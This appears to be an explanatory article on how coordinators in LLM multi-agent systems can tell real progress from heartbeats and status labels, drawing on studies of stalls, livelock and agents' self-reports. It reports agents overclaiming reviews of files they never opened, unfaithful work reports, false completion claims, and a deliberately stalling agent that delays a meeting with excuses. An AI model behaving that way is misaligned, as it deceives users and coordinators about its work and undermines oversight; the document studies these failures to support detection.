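# Verifying that agents in multi-agent systems are making real progress

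## What a status signal shows, and how a task stays open without work

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents, now mostly programs that run on a large language model (LLM), that divide a piece of work among themselves. Most such systems have a coordinator, the program or agent that assigns tasks and records who holds them. An agent that takes on a task is a worker, and the record that a worker holds a task is a claim. Claims keep other workers away from a task, so that two agents do not do the same job or overwrite each other's files. But if the holder of a claim is not working on the task, nobody is, and the task and everything that depends on it stall.

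Coordinators seldom look at the work itself. They rely on signals: a status label, sometimes a percentage or a sentence of prose, and a heartbeat, which is a small message that a worker sends at intervals to show that it is still running. Heartbeats are an old tool of distributed computing, where the fault to catch is usually a crash. A crashed process stops sending messages, and after a set time the system raises an alarm. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for reporting agents' states, keeps this rule: the server marks an agent as unreachable when nothing has arrived for 2.5 heartbeat intervals. LLM agents crash too, but they can also fail in many ways while their heartbeats keep arriving, and this rule catches none of those failures.

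### Four facts behind one label

A label such as "in progress" does not distinguish between four conditions. The worker can be live, meaning that its process exists and can send messages, and a heartbeat is evidence only of this. The worker can be active, meaning that it is calling its model, opening files, running commands or answering other agents. The task can be advancing, meaning that parts of it that were unfinished an hour ago are now finished. Finally, the result can be correct.

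Current status labels mix these things up. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a common format for delegating tasks between agents, has a task state called "working", which Gosmar and colleagues describe as "In progress". They point out that A2A's task states don't show whether the agent behind the task is healthy, or even alive. Their own draft, ASP, splits an agent's state into separate dimensions, including its lifecycle, its health and the state of each task, so an agent can be online, degraded and working at the same time. This makes it easier to tell a running worker from a healthy one, but it cannot show whether the work is correct, because ASP messages are designed to carry states and never the content of the work. A label can also depend only on the form of a message. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found that in the coding agent OpenHands, a model reply with text and no tool call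 sets the status to FINISHED.

A coordinator needs a measure of progress that the worker cannot raise just by sending messages. The usual approach is to split the task into work units, which are parts that can be checked separately, and have a verifier check them. A verifier is the test, program, model or person that decides whether an output is valid. Verified progress is the number of distinct work units that have passed a check the worker does not control, so passing the same test ten times still counts as one unit. A progress signal is anything a worker sends that the coordinator accepts as a sign of advancing work, such as a percentage, a status label or a counter of completed steps. It may or may not track verified progress.

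### Twelve files and a blocked worker

Suppose a worker has to convert 12 files, each with its own test. A healthy worker needs about 6 minutes per file, so the whole job should take about 72 minutes. Ninety-five percent of files pass their test within 15 minutes. A separate thread in the worker's process sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds.

Files 1, 2 and 3 pass at minutes 6, 12 and 18. Then the main loop (the part of the program that converts the files) blocks on a tool call that never returns. The heartbeat thread doesn't depend on that call, so it keeps sending heartbeats.

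It makes sense to give the heartbeat its own thread, because one long model call or slow build can occupy the main loop for minutes, and a worker that stopped sending heartbeats each time would look dead when it was fine. But a separate thread also allows the case that Gosmar and colleagues describe, in which an agent keeps reporting that it is healthy while its main loop has stopped. This is a stall, meaning that the worker is running but its work has stopped advancing.

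Suppose a careful coordinator uses leases, which are claims that expire at a set time unless renewed. Let $h$ be the heartbeat interval and $L$ the length of the lease. Heartbeat $k$ arrives at time $kh$ and moves the expiry to $kh + L$. The next arrives at $(k+1)h$, which is before the expiry whenever $h < L$. With $h$ at 30 seconds and $L$ at two minutes, the lease always has at least 90 seconds left, so it never runs out while the heartbeats continue. Shortening the lease changes nothing as long as it stays above 30 seconds, and a lease below 30 seconds would also take the task away from every healthy worker. The rule doesn't use the number of converted files, so no value of $L$ can make it depend on that number.

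By minute 72, when a healthy worker would have finished, this one has converted three files and sent 144 heartbeats, 108 of them since it blocked at minute 18. If the machine had lost power at minute 18, a coordinator with ASP's timeout would have marked the worker unreachable within about 75 seconds. Because only the main loop failed, the coordinator keeps the task assigned to the worker until the process ends or a person happens to check.

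| Fact | What would show it | The worker at minute 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Running | A heartbeat | Yes: a heartbeat arrived within the last 30 seconds |
| Active | A record of recent model calls, tool calls or edits | No: nothing since the call that never returned |
| Advancing | A further file passing its test | Not since minute 18 |
| Correct | The tests, as far as they are good tests | Files 1 to 3 passed; the other nine do not exist yet |

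At minute 30 the missing fourth file has taken 12 minutes, which is not yet alarming because healthy files sometimes take that long. By minute 33 it has taken 15 minutes, and only one healthy file in twenty takes longer.

### How a task stays open without work

The blocked main loop is the cleanest case because the worker does nothing at all. What it waits for varies: a tool, a model provider that has throttled it, another agent. *T1* (2026), which describes a system for training agents by reinforcement learning on long tasks, reports that in production the failures were indefinite waits and not crashes. A single step there takes about an hour, and one unresponsive participant could hold up a synchronisation point that all the others had to pass. (That is training infrastructure and not a team of agents, but a worker that waits on a silent peer is in the same position.)

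A looping worker looks productive from outside. It might edit file 4, run the test, see it fail, undo the edit and then try the same edit again. It is active the whole time, and its log and bill keep growing. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026), a study of small errors inside multi-agent runs, describes a file-reading agent that kept returning the first page of a PDF instead of going to the relevant pages. Each call itself succeeded, so a coordinator that counted completed steps would have seen the count rise every time, even though the agent was no closer to the pages it needed.

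Two agents can create the same loop by sending a task or question back and forth. Both are then active, and each can truthfully explain why it is waiting. This can happen without either agent misbehaving. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026), honest agents scheduled meetings for the people they served. Runs with one professor's agent and one student's agent, both on GPT-5.4, took 162 messages on average, when a few would have been enough. All ten of those runs ended with a valid booking, but the agents kept thanking and acknowledging each other afterwards. The loops did more harm in group meetings. When the professor's agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and kept a separate context for each conversation, every run with more than one teaching assistant failed, either because different assistants ended up with different times or because the agents kept exchanging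 messages without ever agreeing on a time, which is called livelock. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a malicious agent can also cause livelock or delay on purpose, for instance by delegating work with the instruction to send it straight back.

A worker can also forget a claim. It takes a task, a new instruction or a very long tool output pushes the task out of its working context, and it moves on without releasing the record. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had agents that forgot to release their locks. Heartbeats make this worse because they are usually tied to the worker rather than to the task it claimed. In ASP, an agent sends one heartbeat for itself and may have several tasks open. If the worker in the example forgets the 12 files and spends the afternoon making progress on a different assignment, its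 heartbeats accurately show that it is active, and a coordinator that renews all its claims on each heartbeat will keep the 12 files locked for it.

A worker can also send a false report, such as "9 of 12 files converted" when only three have passed. If its own record shows that it did not do the other six, this is overclaiming. Unlike the cases above, a false report misleads even a coordinator that asks for progress instead of relying on heartbeats. It can also close the task too early. If the worker reports "All 12 converted", the nine missing files may go unnoticed until somebody needs them. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, notes that runs with wrong results often complete without any hard error signal.

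Finally, a worker can answer every message quickly and politely but put the task off each time. Asked about file 4 at minute 40, it replies that it needs to confirm the target format. At minute 50, it says it would rather wait until a colleague's change is in. Both replies may well be true. The worker doesn't go silent, repeat a tool call, or claim finished work that a test could refute, so checks for those signs would miss the delay. This is the case that a direct experiment has tested.

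### The stalling agent

Chugh and colleagues asked whether one bad participant could delay a group without going quiet or telling different agents different things. They set out to disprove the hypothesis that it could not.

The agent of a fictional Professor Alvarez had to agree on a time for a 30-minute staff meeting in a given week with the agents of several teaching assistants, whose course schedules left few slots in common. Each agent had its person's calendar, its goals, and instructions for the messaging tools, but no guidance on how to conduct the conversation. In one configuration all agents used GPT-5.4, and in the other the professor's agent used Claude Opus 4.8 while the rest used GPT-5.4. The agents talked either one to one, with each agent keeping a single context across all its conversations, or in a group channel that delivered all messages to everyone in the same order.

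The experimenters then replaced one honest agent with one that tried to stall. It replied promptly, so it would have passed any liveness check, but it made excuses for why the person it represented could not attend.

| Messaging, teaching assistants | Professor's agent | Success, all honest | Success, one stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to one, 3 | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 20% |
| One to one, 3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 40% |
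| Group channel, 3 | GPT-5.4 | 90% | 0% |
| Group channel, 3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 30% |
| Group channel, 5 | GPT-5.4 | 60% | 10% |
| Group channel, 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 50% |

The honest figures rest on only ten runs each, and success means slightly different things in the two columns (agreement among all agents in one, a booked meeting in the other), so a gap of ten or twenty points would mean little. But the drop from 90% to zero is large enough to matter, and the direction is the same in every row.

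The two models failed differently. With GPT-5.4, the professor's agent often booked a meeting with the assistants who were free, then cancelled it when the stalling agent raised a conflict or asked for a postponement. In one trace, it gave up a settled Wednesday 10:00 slot after a single request to postpone. With Claude Opus 4.8, the professor's agent tended to leave the meeting unbooked while it waited for the professor to decide whether to go ahead without the difficult participant or move the date. In the runs that succeeded, the professor's agent booked a time within the week, kept the booking, and only then asked the professor about postponing.

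One model undid finished work and the other never started it. Chugh and colleagues attribute both failures to the task description, which didn't specify how many participants were enough to go ahead (a quorum) or who had the authority to postpone. The traces fit that reading. The task named a week, which served as a loose deadline, but it included no rule on who could move it, so a participant with no special authority moved it by asking. If the task had set a quorum of, say, three out of four and let only the professor postpone, the professor's agent would not have needed to judge whether the excuses were sincere. It would have booked the meeting and noted one absence.

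The paper proposes a formal contract for each kind of task that specifies the quorum and the right to postpone. The experiments do not test such contracts, so their effect is only a reasonable inference. Scheduling a meeting is also not quite the same as holding a claim on 12 files, because the agents served different people and the stalling agent was only one of several whose presence the meeting seemed to need. But the professor's agent was in a coordinator's position and had the information that the week was passing and no booking was in place. It lacked a rule for acting on that information.

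### Why the cause matters for the remedy and not for detection

At minute 33 of the example, three files have passed, whether the main loop has hung, the worker is repeating the same steps, the worker has misread its instructions, or someone has taken control of it. A coordinator that counts passed files can act without knowing the cause, which it often could not find out. Chugh and colleagues argue that telling strategic deception from honest communication is in many cases impossible, for example when a statement can only be proved true or false later. Gosmar and colleagues argue that a compromised agent can send well-formed heartbeats and false states indefinitely, so no liveness mechanism alone will expose it. If a coordinator had to establish bad intent before acting on missing output, it could not act in the cases where intent is best hidden.

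The coordinator's best response depends on the cause. A hung process needs a restart. A loop may recur after a restart if the worker resumes from the same context with the same failed plan in it, so a fresh worker or a changed instruction is more likely to help. A worker that lacks an input needs that input, and reassigning its task would only give the next worker the same problem. If the worker reported files as converted when they were not, somebody has to check whatever else it reported. If the agent is hostile, revocation, which means ending its claim before the task is done, is not enough. The coordinator also has to cancel the agent's credentials, and even the three files that passed should be rechecked. Diagnosing the cause from the symptom alone can easily lead to mistakes. In the training system that *T1* describes, a job with one unresponsive participant later failed with a timeout,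 and the error message identified the synchronisation point where everybody was waiting instead of the participant that had caused the wait.

A worker may correctly produce no output while it waits for a person to approve a change or for another agent to return part of the work. ASP has separate task states for these situations, and its rules exempt them from being treated as stalls. To detect a stall, the coordinator therefore has to know whether any output is due. The worker can report that it is waiting, but the stalling agent produced a lot of this kind of evidence. A waiting state is much safer to accept when the coordinator can confirm it by finding a pending approval request or by checking with the agent that supposedly has the missing part.

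### Where this sits among known failures of multi-agent systems

Much of the research on how multi-agent systems fail starts from MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected more than 1,600 annotated traces (step-by-step records of runs) from seven multi-agent frameworks and derived their categories from a close analysis of 150 of them. The categories fall into three groups. Failures of system design include repeating steps and not recognising that a task is complete. Misalignment between agents includes ignoring what another agent has said and going ahead without asking for clarification. Verification failures are stopping too early and checking the output badly or not at all.

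A task that stays open without work can come from any of the three. The looping worker is an example of step repetition, the agents that kept thanking each other had missed the end of their task, and weak verification lets a false "done" through. But MAST classifies what agents do in a trace, and it has no category for a process that hangs while still sending heartbeats or for a claim that nobody released. Those problems belong to the coordinator's bookkeeping, and reading the conversation often won't reveal them. Gosmar and colleagues say that tools that only observe the conversation cannot tell whether a silent agent is in the middle of a long model call, waiting for a peer, or stuck.

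Later work that looked at successful runs found that repetition is a poor sign of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) sorted traces of investigation agents by MAST's categories, and step repetition was the most common failure for every model. Yet with Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 71% of the successful traces and 59% of the failed ones. These agents apparently repeat some steps as a normal part of exploring. A rule that revoked a claim at the first repeated step would affect successful runs at least as often as failed ones.

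Huang and colleagues found much the same for small errors in general. They examined 1,828 traces for local errors that did not by themselves decide the outcome, and found at least one in 54.3% of the successful traces and 75.2% of the failed ones. Redundant or repetitive actions made up 16.4% of these errors. The agent that made the error corrected it or worked around it in about a third of cases. A managing agent stepped in for only 9.8%, which matters to anyone who relies on a coordinator. Other agents repaired 1.4%, and 17.6% carried over uncorrected into later work (most of the remainder was trivial). An LLM did the labelling, though two people who audited a sample both agreed with 64 of the 73 labels. More than half the traces come from the MAST collection, so this is partly a reanalysis of the same material.

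Successful runs seem to differ from failed ones in whether the agents recover from errors. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates, in which several agents discuss a question over several rounds. They built a taxonomy from 3,211 failed debates and compared the failures with 500 debates that reached the right answer. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but failures to recover from an error appeared in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones. Although agents in a debate don't claim tasks or hand them over, the finding is a reason to watch whether a worker recovers from its errors, since 91.2% of the successful debates also contained at least one.

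Groups of agents also tend to fail by not finishing. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had LLM agents try to agree on a number when none of them had a stake in which number was chosen. Agreement was unreliable even with no hostile agent present, and it became rarer as the groups grew. Most failures were timeouts and stalled discussions, and few involved corrupted values. They call this a loss of liveness, which in distributed systems theory means that something good eventually happens. That is nearly the opposite of the everyday engineering sense, in which a blocked worker counts as live as long as it sends its heartbeats on time.

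MAST describes failures after they have happened, but designers would rather know which ones to expect. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes a first step towards predicting failures, using agents that forecast market outcomes, and considers such prediction feasible at the scale of its experiment. In a strict pipeline, where each stage passes its output to the next and no stage revisits earlier work, a late stage committed to a confident probability although nobody had verified that the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. All-to-all discussion was more prone to breakdowns between agents. The evidence is a handful of cases, one of which fitted no MAST category cleanly.

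All these counts probably understate the problem of tasks that never end. A trace enters such a collection when its run is over, and Huang and colleagues dropped traces with no verifiable outcome from the MAST collection. A worker that hangs while still sending heartbeats has no outcome until a timeout cuts it off. The trace then contains the timeout, but the data don't include the hours during which the coordinator held the task for that worker.

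## How accurately agents report their own progress

A coordinator can ask any worker that hasn't hung how far it has got, and many systems let the answer steer the run. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* includes a survey of 17 widely used agent frameworks. In 13 of them, a signal that the model generates decides whether the agent continues or stops. The signal may be a marker in the text, a call to a "finish" tool, or simply a turn with no tool call in it. Three frameworks decide from state that they keep themselves, and the documentation of the last one doesn't settle the question. (The survey picked frameworks for coverage, so 13 out of 17 is not an estimate of how common the practice is.)

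Relying on agents' progress reports is reasonable if the reports are usually right, or at least wrong in a predictable direction. Three studies from 2026 tested this by comparing agents' reports with other evidence.

### A progress tag on every message

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* builds on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent with tools helps a simulated customer with problems such as slow mobile data. It leaves the tasks, tools and customer unchanged and adds one instruction, which tells the agent to end every message to the customer with a tag naming the stage of the task. NEEDS_INFO means the agent is still gathering information, READY means it is about to act but has changed nothing yet, POST_OBS means something has changed but the task is not done, and COMPLETED means nothing remains to be done.

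A script determines the true stage before reading the agent's tag. It replays the conversation up to the tagged message in a fresh copy of the environment and checks the resulting state. If nothing has changed, the task is at a pre-action stage. If the benchmark's tests for a solved task pass, the task is complete (on 20 tasks the agent must also have transferred the customer to a human). Anything in between is mid-task. The environment's state doesn't show whether an agent is still asking questions or is ready to act, so either tag counts as correct before the first action.

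Eleven deployments, each a model with its settings, went through all 114 telecom tasks. Four tagged between 0.6% and 10.1% of the messages they were instructed to tag, and the other seven tagged at least 93.2%. The table shows how often these seven gave the correct stage.

| Deployment | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| gpt-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
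| claude-sonnet-5 | 79.5% | about 16% | 84.1% |
| grok-4.6 | 96.4% | about 54% | 92.9% |
| gpt-5.6-sol (JSON wrapper removed) | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| gpt-6-astra (JSON wrapper removed) | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

The tags from gpt-4.1 and gpt-5.5 were good at the start and end of the task but almost useless in between. They also got worse as the work went on, with gpt-5.5's accuracy falling from 21.7% in the first fifth of the mid-task stretch to 7.3% in the last fifth. For both models, every mid-task tag was wrong in 67% of the runs that had at least two mid-task messages. A coordinator therefore gains little by asking the same worker several times and taking the majority answer.

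Part of this may be because the models used READY in its ordinary sense. An agent about to take its fourth step is "ready" in that sense, but the instruction reserved the tag for agents that had changed nothing. If so, the table overstates how badly the models misjudge their progress, but a coordinator that relies on the tag's defined meaning is still misinformed.

The "JSON wrapper" in two of the rows refers to gpt-5.6-sol and gpt-6-astra sometimes putting their whole reply, including the tag, inside JSON, a format for structured data. The study's parser rejected these replies because it only accepted a tag at the very end of plain text. gpt-6-astra wrapped all 1,091 of its scored messages and scored 0% at every stage. With the wrapper removed and the tag parser unchanged, it scored 100% mid-task. gpt-5.6-sol wrapped about a third of its messages, and its mid-task score rose from 28.6% to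 42.3% with the same correction. The paper treats the corrected figures as a diagnostic because the agents did break the required format. A coordinator using the strict parser would have received no usable reports from gpt-6-astra, even though its mid-task reports were the most accurate.

gpt-6-astra and gemini-3.8-flash have the opposite weakness from the older models, since they hold up mid-task but often fail to report that the work is finished. Claude Opus 5, which ran on only part of the task set, does the same, with 94.7% mid-task and 63.6% after completion. Every wrong tag from these three after completion names an earlier stage.

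This may also reflect caution. After handing a customer over to a human, gpt-6-astra never used COMPLETED (0 of 18 messages), perhaps because the customer's problem was still unsolved. In other tasks, it never used COMPLETED before the customer had written something like "thanks" or "it works" (0 of 42), and an agent on a support line arguably should wait for that. These are only associations, so they can't confirm that caution is the cause. Either way, a coordinator that waits for "completed" before assigning the next task would wait too long.

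### Which way the reports err

In five deployments, agents' progress tags are least accurate mid-task. Of the well-formed but wrong tags at that stage, 82–90% name a stage before any action, depending on the deployment, and the rest claim completion. So when these agents misreport their progress mid-task, they understate it far more often than they overstate it, the opposite of what someone worried about idle agents would expect.

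The counts for gpt-5.5 show how little a "not started yet" tag is worth. The model tagged 469 of its 472 pre-action messages correctly. It also sent about 630 messages mid-task, with a wrong or missing tag on roughly 560, and if 82–90% of the well-formed wrong ones named a pre-action stage, that adds another 430 to 500 such tags. When this agent reported that it had not acted yet, it was right only about half the time. (The proportion depends on how many messages fall into each stage, so it would differ in another system.)

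A coordinator that trusts workers' reports can drop agents that are working and keep agents that are idle. If it reassigns any task whose worker still reports READY after half an hour, it could take the job from the worker with 12 files to convert when seven are already done. The next worker would then inherit a partly changed task labelled as untouched. And if the original worker has finished all 12 files but reports that it is still working, it keeps its claim on a finished task.

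An agent can misreport its progress and still solve the task. One gpt-5.5 run did so after wrongly reporting READY in both of its mid-task tags. Agents can also claim completion when the task isn't done. In τ²-bench's mode without a customer, the agent ends the run by calling a function named done. One agent called it when the measured data speed was 27.5 Mbps and the task required at least 200. Runs that ended with this call scored zero on 63 of 114 tasks with gpt-4.1 and on 30 with gpt-5.5, though a zero score doesn't by itself prove that the agent falsely claimed completion.

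### The same duty in a scripted test

StageIF uses 12 scripted scenarios from scheduling and customer support, because experimenters can't choose where the reporting points fall in a natural conversation. All the text before the test point is fixed, including the assistant's earlier turns, and the model writes only the next reply. The correct stage is known before the model answers.

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to move a meeting to Friday and then notify the participants. After the tool call that moves the meeting succeeds, the agent should tell the user that it will send the notifications next and add the tag for "work under way". It can fail in four ways: it can send the notifications without reporting, write a reply without a tag, garble the tag, or give the wrong stage. Each scenario has five test points. The agent should report at the first four and make a tool call without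 reporting at the fifth.

Six of the seven deployments that passed the initial checks were 29.4 to 89.3 percentage points more accurate at the finished stage than on average over the earlier stages. The most extreme, qwen3.5-35b-a3b, was correct 97.9% of the time once the task was finished, 1.2% when it was ready to act, and 2.9% after the first of two steps. For gpt-5.5, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The seven deployments answered at 50,400 test points, but these are repetitions of 12 scenarios, so the effective sample is much smaller.

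Agents failed differently in StageIF than in τ²-bench. They rarely reported the wrong stage in StageIF, doing so in at most 13.6% of replies after the first step and under 2% elsewhere. Most failures were missing tags or tool calls made in place of a report. In the baseline condition of a follow-up batch, at the two points where agents could have acted, they made a tool call instead of reporting in 48.1% of cases and left out the tag in 25.4%. Many of these agents had continued working when they should have stopped to report, so a missing report in the middle of a task is weak evidence of a stall.

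StageIF can't show what causes the drop, because the stage of the task, the length of the conversation and the available actions all change together. Claude Opus 5 was cautious about finished work on τ²-bench but scored 98.8% at the finished point in StageIF, so its caution seems specific to τ²-bench.

### What reminders and hints changed

The missing and wrong reports don't seem to come mainly from the model losing track of the stage. Stating the true stage in the context hardly helped. On the six deployments with a significant gap, the upper end of the confidence interval for the improvement was at most a sixth of the gap. Replacing the stage with a constant word, so that the model had nothing to work out, didn't close the gap either.

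A reminder placed directly before the reply cut missing tags from 25.4% to 16.6%, but the rate of tool calls in place of a report barely changed (48.1% before, 49.7% after). The largest overall gain was 9.3 points. In a separate comparison on four deployments, turning on the models' reasoning changed accuracy at the earlier stages by −12.5 to +7.5 points, compared with gaps of 52 to 88 points.

Agents almost always mark their final reply when asked, but they often omit status reports earlier, when a coordinator could still catch a stall and step in. Nine deployments complied 99.0% of the time when asked only to add a marker to the final reply. When asked to include a plain sentence with each result saying whether the task was still in progress, they complied 43.7% of the time, even with close paraphrases accepted. Compliance was 57.4% for the machine-readable tag.

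In one test, the experimenters took away a tool that the agent needed for the remaining step and assigned that step to another system. The same work was still unfinished, yet false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine deployments. The experimenters made both changes at once, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of either. But the combination is common in teams of agents, where one worker does its part and another has the tools for the next. An agent that reports "completed" may then mean only that its own part is done, and a coordinator that doesn't track the parts separately could close the whole task.

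Poor reporting can also reduce the number of tasks agents complete. In live runs of the scenarios with eight deployments, the completion rate was 13.0 percentage points lower in a setup that relied on progress markers than in one that ended the agent's turn whenever it made no tool call. Missing markers ended 22.7% of the marker runs, while premature claims of completion ended 1.6%. The two setups also had different instructions, so the stopping rule may not account for the whole difference. Under the tool-call rule, 45.5% of runs stalled because the agent sent a message when it should have acted and the user had nothing to add.

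### Reviews of files that nobody opened

An agent's final report contains more specific claims than a stage tag, such as which files the agent has read, and these can be checked directly against a log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test built on this idea.

The test has five review jobs: a security audit, a review of an infrastructure configuration, a release check, a check of mathematical proofs and planning a software team's next sprint. Each job has 100 to 519 files, which all fit into the context window of every proprietary model tested, so the work is long but feasible. The prompt asks the agent to report how it scoped its review. Twelve models ran each job 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code jobs, for a total of 1,140 runs.

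The harness records everything that tool calls bring into an agent's context. A file counts as touched if the agent or one of its subagents has seen at least one line found only in that file. This standard is generous because an agent gets credit for a thousand-line file after seeing a single line. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs.

Of these 774 incomplete runs, 80.4% produced misleading reports, with 52.8% explicitly claiming a full review and another 27.5% not mentioning the gap. The remaining 19.6% disclosed it. Misleading rates ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In a subtler case, GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents, and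 the report omitted that the agent had never opened 85 of them.

Checking a report's accuracy doesn't require judging what the agent intended. If an agent reports reading 240 files and the log shows only one, the claim is false, whether the agent lied, lost count or repeated a phrase that usually ends such reports. The quality of the review doesn't affect whether the report is accurate either. An agent that skipped half the files has overclaimed if it says it read them all, even if it found every defect, but not if it disclosed the gap, however poor its review.

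Claude Opus 4.8 made the remaining judgement, which was whether the text of a report amounts to a claim of full coverage. Smyth and colleagues had it judge every incomplete run eight times, and it gave the same verdict all eight times in 91.1% of those runs. Most disagreements were between a false claim and an omission, which both count as misleading. This test shows that the judge is consistent but doesn't establish whether its verdicts are correct.

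Each job contained one to four planted defects to test whether the gaps mattered. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted their gaps missed 76.8%. These rates pool jobs of different difficulty, and admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to find, so the rates don't measure how honesty affects a review. Defects went unreported mostly because the agents hadn't read the relevant lines, and a false claim of full coverage gives no one else a reason to check them. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the relevant lines had reached them and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

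Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards the appearance of completion, because a confident summary takes little effort and tedious work takes a lot, but they didn't test this. OpenAI had earlier tried to reduce false claims by training a model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. These rates don't necessarily apply to all agent work, because the experimenters designed the jobs to require thorough reading after simpler ones had failed to produce the behaviour reliably.

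### What delegation changed

Six of the models also ran the same five jobs under two further conditions. In one, the agent had instructions to give substantial parts of the review to subagents, which are other agents that it starts and directs. In the other, it had instructions to do everything itself. Each condition had 600 runs, and all the agents complied.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
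|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs that left files untouched | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among those runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all 600 runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegation made complete reviews more common, so the total number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. But when a delegated review was incomplete, the final report almost never said so, and the number of reports that admitted this fell from 66 to 12. The change came mainly from the Claude models, where the share of incomplete runs with a misleading report rose from 65% to 88%. For the GPT models, that share was already above 90%.

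This has at least two possible explanations. Delegation may have let agents finish the reviews they would otherwise have admitted were incomplete, so the unfinished reviews that remained were those with less candid reports. Or the delegating agent may not know what its subagents skipped, because it sees their summaries but not what they read. Smyth and colleagues point out that Anthropic acknowledges the second kind of problem for Claude Opus 5, which can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it scored only the final report to the user, so it doesn't show whether an error began in a subagent's summary or in the delegating agent's account of it.

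Agents can also report accurately on work they delegate. In one release check, Claude Fable 5 split 221 files among six subagents, which together read every line. Claude then checked each serious finding against the source, and its report described the whole process correctly. The check found all four planted defects.

### Work reports in real coding sessions

Both of these studies gave agents tasks that researchers had prepared. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) instead examines SWE-chat, a collection of sessions in which developers worked with coding agents in public repositories. The paper calls a report unfaithful if it contains a claim about the agent's work that the agent's records contradict or don't support.

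They first collected cases in which an agent admitted an error after a user challenged its claim, and sorted 339 such claims into four categories.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done", but had pushed to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
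| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presented a guess about silent audio as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check for the previous version |

(A claim can belong to more than one category.) In most of these examples, the agent had done real work and real checks had passed. A coordinator that asked for passing tests in the first row's case would have received genuine ones, but they didn't check whether the change had reached the place where the user needed it. The collection includes only errors that a user noticed and the agent conceded, so errors nobody noticed could be distributed quite differently from the shares shown here.

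After a user challenged a false report, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes, and the slowest tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. The recorded time leaves out the gaps before the user's next message, so it understates the interruption. It also includes finishing work that the agent should have done in the first place, so not all of it is due to the false report.

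To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of sessions and took one report from each. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. One researcher annotated the reports and another verified the result. They did not count claims as unfaithful if they couldn't confirm or refute them from the records, so the true share in this sample may be higher. The developers were early adopters who had opted in to having their sessions logged, and the sample included no company codebases.

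Most of these unfaithful claims are probably minor. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them. That figure counts sessions with a severe case, while the 37% counts reports with any unfaithful claim, even one as small as a wrong number of to-do items. A coordinator still can't ignore the smaller errors, because the next worker may build on a wrong count or version just as it would on a false report that the task is done.

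Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, which gives the language model GPT-6 Astra the report and the records from before it, along with checks based on the four categories. The model compares each claim with the evidence. The baseline gave the same model the same material and a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (recall) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
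| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for unfaithful claims and one for faithful claims, each combining precision and recall. The test covered 2,356 claims, and the published rates imply that about one in five was unfaithful, that the detector missed roughly 60 of these, and that it raised about 40 false alarms. In one false alarm, an agent said that an installation command had created a file. The file had been absent before, the command had succeeded, and it normally creates that file, but the detector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the human annotations may share some of the detector's errors, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

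### How far these results apply to teams of agents

The percentages from the three studies don't measure the same error rate, because each study checked a different kind of report against a different kind of evidence.

| Study | What the agent reports | What it is compared with | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage tags and StageIF | The current stage, during the work | The state of the environment, or a script | A simulated customer and the program running the agent |
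| OverclaimBench | What it reviewed, at the end | A log of what it and its subagents read | A user |
| SWE-chat reports | Any checkable claim about its work | The conversation and tool records | A developer |

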